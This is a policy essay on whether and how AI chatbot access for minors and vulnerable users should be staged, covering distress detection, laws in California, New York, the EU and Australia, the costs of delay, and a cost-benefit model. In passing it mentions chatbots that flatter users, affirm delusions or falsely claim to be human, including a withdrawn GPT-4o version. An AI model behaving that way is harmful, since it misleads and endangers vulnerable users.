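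The harm from misclassifying a user depends on how the company acts on the mistake. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm if it happens rarely. Locking people out of their accounts, or telling their families that they may be psychotic, is far more serious. An adult mistaken for a minor can show a passport, but someone mistaken for a psychiatric patient has no simple way to prove otherwise.

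Detection also requires intimate data, because the signs are in what people write about their fears, their medication and things they have told no one else. The Next Web quotes OpenAI's head of youth and families as saying that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company alerts a parent. This should reduce false alarms, but it also means staff read some of a teenager's most private messages. Users who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot, which would make them harder to detect and might keep some from getting help.

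Distress detection is a poor way to decide who gets access because it works only once someone is already talking to the chatbot. It is more useful as a safeguard during a conversation, when the chatbot can become more careful, stop encouraging an idea or suggest a person to call.

A company could also let users ask for protection. Someone with bipolar disorder could set a nightly time limit while they are well and choose a friend for the company to contact if they try to remove it. This would miss people who have never been ill or don't expect to relapse, but it would not require the company to guess anyone's diagnosis.

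### A safe default for everyone

If a company can't tell which users are vulnerable, it can give everyone the protections it designed for them. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore, told Koh that safety filters for young people should be the default for all users.

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, describes a more detailed version. The default chatbot would flatter users less and would not imitate human feelings or engage in romantic or sexual conversation. Adults could create an account to switch some of these features back on. Everyone would get break reminders every two hours. The report notes that both adults and minors have experienced emotional harm linked to chatbots, which is a good reason to give adults some protections too.

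The main advantage is that a missed case does less damage. A man with memory problems would get a chatbot that doesn't claim to be a woman waiting for him in New York, even if the company knew nothing about his stroke. Fewer people would also need an age check. Suppose a tenth of the 100,000 minors in the example tried to unlock the adult features, and 8% of those got through, roughly the median rate for 17-year-olds in NIST's test. Then 800 minors would have those features instead of 20,000. The real number could be much higher if more minors tried or found a way around the check.

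However, adults would lose some features. The teen version of ChatGPT restricts graphic violence and romantic, sexual or violent role-play, so a crime novelist might find it useless for some scenes, and a lonely adult might miss a chatbot that sounded affectionate. Adults who wanted these features back would have to give up some privacy. JCOTS also mentions a possible legal objection in the US, where the constitution protects people's right to receive speech as well as to speak.

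Some safeguards restrict adults more than others. Hardly anyone benefits from a chatbot that insists it is human or agrees with a user's delusion that the neighbours are sending secret messages, so companies should fix those faults for everybody. Age checks make more sense for features that many adults value and that are clearly riskier for minors, such as erotic role-play.

### What the law requires

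American states have moved faster than Congress to regulate AI. Levy (2026) wrote in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* at the end of October that Congress was doing little. The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Main effect on access or protection |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Extra protections on companion chatbots for users known to be minors |
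| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed on 10 September 2026 | Age checks for all users, or protections for minors applied to everyone |
| New York, S9051B | Signed on 28 October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Ban on 12 types of feature for minors and for users of unchecked age |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Ban on AI that harmfully exploits certain vulnerabilities |
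| Australia, social media age limit | In force since December 2025 | No accounts for under-16s on major social media platforms |
| US, GUARD Act | Introduced in Congress, not passed | No companion chatbots for minors |

#### California and New York

SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For minors, they must also remind users that the chatbot isn't human, suggest a break every three hours and block sexually explicit material. A company has these extra duties only if it knows that the user is a minor, which weakens the law. JCOTS adds that the law has many exemptions and that no technical agency can clarify its vaguer terms.

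Adam's Law closes much of this gap by requiring a company either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A company can no longer avoid its duties by not asking users' ages.

New York takes a similar approach. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the law covers more than products sold as companions and that fines can reach $25,000 per violation. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that companies must offer several ways to prove age, at least one without a government ID, and delete the data afterwards.

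The banned features in New York include flattery and simulated emotional relationships. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) asks where ordinary encouragement becomes flattery. A cautious company might make its chatbot rather cold for anyone who declines an age check.

#### The EU and Australia

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if this distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act uses a definition of disability that includes long-term mental impairments, so schizophrenia would probably count, but a suicidal crisis two weeks after a bereavement might not. Article 5 also doesn't specify how companies should find out which users are vulnerable.

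Australia's age limit for social media does not apply to stand-alone chatbots. Separate industry codes, in effect since March 2026, require age checks on chatbots that could expose children to material such as pornography or the promotion of self-harm. The codes restrict what minors can see but do not bar minors from chatbots altogether.

#### Proposals in Congress

The GUARD Act would go further by barring minors from companion chatbots and requiring age verification for every account. JCOTS listed the bill as introduced in August 2026. JCOTS also argues that the distinction between companion and general chatbots makes little sense for policy, since people use both for company. A lonely teenager barred from companion chatbots could turn to a general one, as may have happened when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors.

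A milder bill, the KIDS Act, had passed the House of Representatives by then. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours.

#### Evidence before access

None of these laws and bills appears to require evidence from one group of users before a company admits the next. California comes closest. Levy reports that legislation signed there in September requires developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit. The audit determines whether the company complies with the law, not whether a group of teenagers used the model for several months without getting worse.

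A related EU rule requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to consider the likely effects on under-18s and other vulnerable groups as part of managing risk. But general chatbots usually fall outside that class, and considering an effect doesn't necessarily mean testing for it.

Another American bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year government study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would not keep minors off chatbots in the meantime, and it would stop states from passing their own laws on the same matters.

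## What delay costs the people who are kept waiting

A teenager who has to wait for a useful chatbot loses whatever it would have done for them in the meantime, and may spend that time with a worse one. These losses are easy to miss because nobody files a report about a student who failed an exam for lack of a tutor, while a death linked to a chatbot reaches the news and the courts. People in medicine have known about this problem for longer.

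### Children as "therapeutic orphans"

Researchers once used children quite freely as test subjects. *Model Based Evaluation of Hypersensitivity Adverse Drug Reactions to Antimicrobial Agents* mentions a smallpox vaccine trial on 48 children in Philadelphia in 1802. It attributes the later decline in testing on children to two disasters: Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibiotic syrup that poisoned Americans in 1937, and thalidomide, a sedative that caused malformations in babies whose mothers took it while pregnant. Governments responded by tightening the rules on drugs, which unintentionally led companies to leave children out of most research.

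*A New Ethical Challenge for Institutional Review Boards* recounts that from 1962, American manufacturers put disclaimers on their drug labels saying they had not tested the drug in children. In 1968 the paediatrician Harry Shirkey complained that children had become "therapeutic orphans".

*Paediatric Rheumatology Fails to Meet Current Benchmarks* reports that 81% of medicines in the US carried such a disclaimer in 1991. Doctors still prescribed the drugs to children, so leaving children out of trials had not kept them from taking the drugs. Labels improved slowly. According to *Current Status of Pediatric Labeling in China*, the share of American drug labels with adequate information on children rose from 22% in 1975 to 41% in 2009.

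*Rational Use of Medicine in Children* doesn't accept Shirkey's idea. It traces the disclaimers to premature babies harmed by antibiotics in the 1950s and to companies' fear of lawsuits. It also objects to defining childhood by an administrative age limit, which the FDA set at 16 in 1979. That objection is fair for a 16-year-old, but it doesn't help a doctor choose a dose for a baby.

### Pregnant women and the COVID-19 vaccines

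Pfizer and Moderna excluded pregnant women from the large trials of their COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. When countries began vaccinating that December, there was almost no evidence on using the vaccines in pregnancy. The US let pregnant women choose whether to be vaccinated, while Britain advised against vaccinating them routinely until April 2021.

Tens of thousands of American women chose to take the vaccine while pregnant within eleven weeks of its rollout, without trial evidence on whether they should. Shimabukuro and colleagues (2021), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, used a federal monitoring system in which 35,691 people had reported being pregnant by the end of February. They found no obvious safety problems, although they could say little yet about vaccination early in pregnancy.

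Stock and colleagues (2022) linked health records across Scotland for *Nature Medicine* and found that 32.3% of women who gave birth in October 2021 had received two doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 77.4% of all women aged 18 to 44. Between December 2020 and that October, 104 pregnant women with COVID-19 went into critical care, and 102 of them were unvaccinated. These figures overstate the vaccine's protection, because hardly any pregnant women could get it in the first few months. Prasad and colleagues (2022) pooled later studies in *Nature Communications* and found 15% lower odds of stillbirth after vaccination, though part of that difference may exist because healthier women were more likely to get vaccinated.

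The missing trial does not explain all of the low uptake, since false rumours about fertility were also spreading, but it left midwives with little to say in reply. Pfizer started a trial in pregnant women in February 2021 and planned to enrol about 4,000, but stopped at roughly 350. By then many countries were recommending the vaccine in pregnancy, which left few women willing to risk getting a placebo.

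Thalidomide made caution understandable, but women had taken the drug during pregnancy without any adequate test of whether that was safe. Its history is a better argument for early testing than for leaving pregnant women out of trials.

### How many minors already use chatbots

Most American teenagers have already used a chatbot. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025, and 64% said they used one. These were some of their purposes:

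| Purpose | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 57% |
| Help with schoolwork | 54% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% |
| Casual conversation | 16% |
| Emotional support or advice | 12% |

The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) notes that 26% of teens in Pew's 2024 survey had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The newer question covered all chatbots, so the increase from 26% to more than half probably somewhat overstates the growth in use.

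Younger children use chatbots too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used one, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children, although ChatGPT's minimum age is 13. Some of these children will have used services that allow younger users with a parent's approval, but the age limit has not kept most of them away from chatbots.

Survey estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for company differ widely. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* cites a survey in which 52% of teenagers were regular users of AI companions, while only 16% told Pew they had casual conversations with chatbots. The surveys must have defined "companion" and "conversation" differently, and neither figure measures how many teenagers are attached to a chatbot.

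Use for mental health is also growing, though the growth seems to have come from occasional users. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that in February and March 2025, 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 19.2% by November. But the share of those users who asked at least once a month fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so about 8% of all young people were asking monthly in both surveys. The wording changed slightly between the surveys, and each had only about 1,000 respondents.

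In the November survey, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for such advice had told nobody. People who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot (27.7%). The vulnerable users a company might plan to admit at a late stage are therefore already using chatbots, often without any adult knowing.

### How good the evidence of benefit is

In the November survey, 91.7% of young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found it helpful, but only 25.0% found it very helpful. McBain and colleagues warn that the ratings may partly reflect flattery. This is a serious problem for evidence based on user ratings, because users also liked the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw for flattering them.

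About 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 have a major depressive episode in a given year, and 40% of them get no mental health care. Even a slightly helpful chatbot might be very valuable to those who go without. The best evidence that a chatbot could help is the Therabot trial, but its participants were adults and staff read the chatbot's replies.

Experiments in education have had mixed results. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes of Turkish high school students, nearly 1,000 in all, to practise maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. These gains did not carry over to a later exam without AI, in which students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised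 without AI, and the tutor group did about as well as them.

Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and that nearly two-thirds of those users let the AI do the thinking. Common Sense Media also found that children who struggle to concentrate on assignments were more likely to use AI for schoolwork every week (56%, compared with 45% of other children). These children may benefit most from a patient AI tutor, but they may also be harmed most if the AI does the work for them.

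Underserved students can gain more when teachers are involved. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary students worked with an AI tutor under a teacher's guidance. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on tests than students outside the programme, a large gain for six weeks. The comparison students got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teachers.

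There are many promising stories about AI helping disabled users, but few trials. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2024) gave 16 blind or partially sighted people an app that describes photographs and asked them to keep diaries for two weeks. The participants used it for tasks such as avoiding contact with dangerous objects, but rated their satisfaction at only 2.76 out of 5. Such an app is valuable because its users can't see the picture well, but that also makes its mistakes harder for them to catch.

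### What people use instead

People excluded from one chatbot can still use many others. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes tests of five AI therapy apps with more than 3,100 exchanges. The testers rated one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk, and teenagers can download it. A depressed 15-year-old whom OpenAI turned away could use that app instead, or open a ChatGPT account with a false date of birth and get the adult version.

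It isn't known how many would do this. Some would stop using chatbots, ask a parent, or go back to a search engine. There is little data even on where minors went after Character.AI ended open-ended chat for them.

### The case against making people wait

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) argues that today's teenagers will live with AI as adults and need to learn to use it. It compares keeping them away until 18 to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet or search engines. Nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week to learn, find information, build skills or be productive. OpenAI accepts that access must come with protections designed for teenagers, and promises to put their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) adds that safe AI can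 lower barriers for underserved young people.

The argument is strong against a ban until adulthood but much weaker against a delay of a few months, which would hardly leave anyone unprepared for working life. The usage figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because it presumably counts a teenager who looks up a single fact and may spend the rest of the week confiding in the chatbot. OpenAI mentions promising early results for Study Mode but gives no numbers in the post.

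The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, objects to bans on several grounds. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from August 2026, argues that a ban would:

- cut young people off from support that is available at any hour, in a country short of mental health professionals
- require age checks for everyone, at a cost to adults' privacy and perhaps their constitutional right to free speech
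- take the decision away from parents, who know how mature their child is
- fail anyway, because children often get round such bans.

ITIF would rather have parents set a "child flag" once on a device. Apps would have to check the flag before showing age-restricted content. ITIF also wants better parental controls, crisis referrals and more public research on how AI companions affect children.

ITIF's most important point is that *safe* chatbots can provide support at any hour, but the two sides disagree about whether chatbots are safe. ITIF also defends flattering chatbots partly because users prefer them, even when the advice is bad. That preference gives a company little reason to think that a lonely teenager is better off with one. ITIF's warning about privacy is more persuasive, especially as it applies to teenagers who have good reason to keep their chats about sexuality from their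 parents.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post written around the end of June 2026, makes a different argument, about the general public. It focuses on the gap between the models that companies use internally and those everyone else can use. The post argues that if a company holds back its best model but keeps using it to build the next one, power concentrates in a few hands, and outsiders understand less about what AI can do and have less time to react. It tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own internal use. It acknowledges that release can help people with dangerous aims and speed up rival developers, and that its conclusions are far from certain.

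The argument that restricting access concentrates power applies mainly to the step from selected experts to the public. If all adults can use a model, keeping 14-year-olds out for three months does almost nothing to concentrate power. The argument would also apply if a law required companies to finish testing with every vulnerable group before releasing a model to anyone. Staged expansion avoids this problem by giving robust adults access while the other tests continue.

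### The replies

Not everyone who wants proof first wants minors kept out for good. Torney and Radesky welcomed a separate mode for minors. The child safety experts in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* agreed that the new mode needed extensive independent testing before anyone could recommend it. Tech Justice Law, which represents bereaved families, also asked for outside testing because it doesn't trust companies to police themselves (Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*).

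The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* went further in October and called for a pause in marketing and in teenagers' use. One of its reasons was that unreliable safeguards can be worse than they look, because a parent who expects an alert may watch less closely. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, told Fried that the August plans could still lead the industry, but that the engineering did not yet match what had been announced. He advised parents to find their children other help with homework and life's difficulties. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who was not involved in the tests, told NPR that "AI is not ready for children yet" and warned against experimenting on them.

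Siegel's advice works for a family that can pay for a tutor or find a therapist, but it offers little to a teenager who has neither or who doesn't want their parents to know. A pause could also leave some teenagers less protected. OpenAI can most easily exclude those who have given their real age, and some of them would probably register again as adults and lose the protections that did work, such as the refusal of explicit sexual role-play.

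The comparison with social media supports both sides. Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, said at the Institute's launch that society risks repeating the mistake of exposing children to a new technology without adequate safeguards (Common Sense Media). But Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, points out that even after 20 years, scientists agree on little about how social media affects young people. If access to chatbots had to wait for that kind of consensus, today's children would be adults before they got it. Anyone who demands proof before allowing access therefore needs to say how much evidence would be enough and set a deadline for getting it.

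### A rough calculation

Suppose a company could either open a chatbot to a group now or spend *d* months testing it first. Waiting costs each person *b*, the value of a month's access, for each of those months. In return, testing might find a serious fault. Let *p* be the probability that there is one and *q* the probability that testing finds it. If the company released the chatbot first, the fault would harm a share *r* of users each month, at a cost *H* per case, for the *D* months it took to notice and fix it. Waiting is better when

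p × q × r × D × H > b × d

If a million teenagers wait three months for access worth $20 a month to each of them, the delay costs them $60 million. In this example, there is also a 20% chance of a fault and a 50% chance that testing finds it. If testing misses it, the fault takes 12 months to fix. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Users seriously harmed each month, if there is a fault | Expected cases prevented by waiting | Cost of waiting per case prevented |
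|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2 | $50 million |

US government agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million. At that value, waiting would be worthwhile if it prevented more than about one death per 260,000 users a month, or about 4.6 a year per 100,000 users. The normal suicide rate at ages 15 to 19 is around 10 a year per 100,000, so a fault would have to raise suicides by nearly half to justify the delay on deaths alone. If every death came with 20 less serious harms, each valued at a twentieth as much as a death, a rise of about a quarter would be enough.

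The result also depends on what the teenagers do while they wait. If they keep using an older model that is nearly as good, they might lose $2 a month instead of $20, and every figure in the last column would fall by nine-tenths. But if half of them move to a worse app that seriously harms an extra 1 in 10,000 users a month, it would harm 150 of them over three months, more than the 120 whom waiting protects in the second row.

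The decision therefore depends mainly on how much the new chatbot raises or lowers the rate of serious harm compared with whatever its users would otherwise turn to. People might disagree about the value of a month's access by a factor of five or ten, but the rates in the table differ by a factor of a thousand, and the true rate could be zero. Surveys can't narrow this range, because they count users and collect opinions. Tests with simulated users can't either, because they count bad replies, and nobody knows how many bad replies it takes to hurt someone.

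An average can also be misleading here. A depressed teenager without a therapist may get far more than $20 a month in value from a good chatbot but also face a far higher risk than average from a bad one, so the calculation is worth repeating for each group.

### Delaying access without delaying testing

A company can include some members of a group in supervised tests early on while still withholding general access from the group. Pfizer could have started its trial in pregnant women while the main adult trial was still running, once animal studies had raised no safety concerns. An AI company could similarly test a model with a few hundred teenagers while adults are using it. If the tests finish by the time the company would have opened access anyway, *d* falls to zero and the other teenagers lose nothing by waiting.

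Research with chatbots is easier in some ways than research with social media. Masiello, whose firm advises several AI companies, notes that a chatbot conversation usually involves only one person's data, and that users can often export and donate their chats. Researchers can also build a separate version of a chatbot for a study without recruiting the participants' friends. They could then test whether break reminders make real teenagers stop, rather than only whether the reminders appear.

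The participants would take on some risk. But if 300 teenagers used a faulty chatbot for three months and it seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 users a month, the expected number of cases would be 0.09, and staff would be there to help. Because serious harm would probably be too rare to show up in such a small group, researchers would have to look for early signs of it, such as losing sleep, or dropping friends to talk to the chatbot. For teenagers who already use a chatbot every day, joining such a study would mainly add supervision.

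Recruitment would be harder because researchers normally need a parent's permission, and most young people who ask chatbots about their mental health have told nobody. A study that recruits only through parents would miss many of them. Clinics and school counsellors could reach some, and an ethics committee can sometimes waive parental permission when asking for it would put a teenager at risk.
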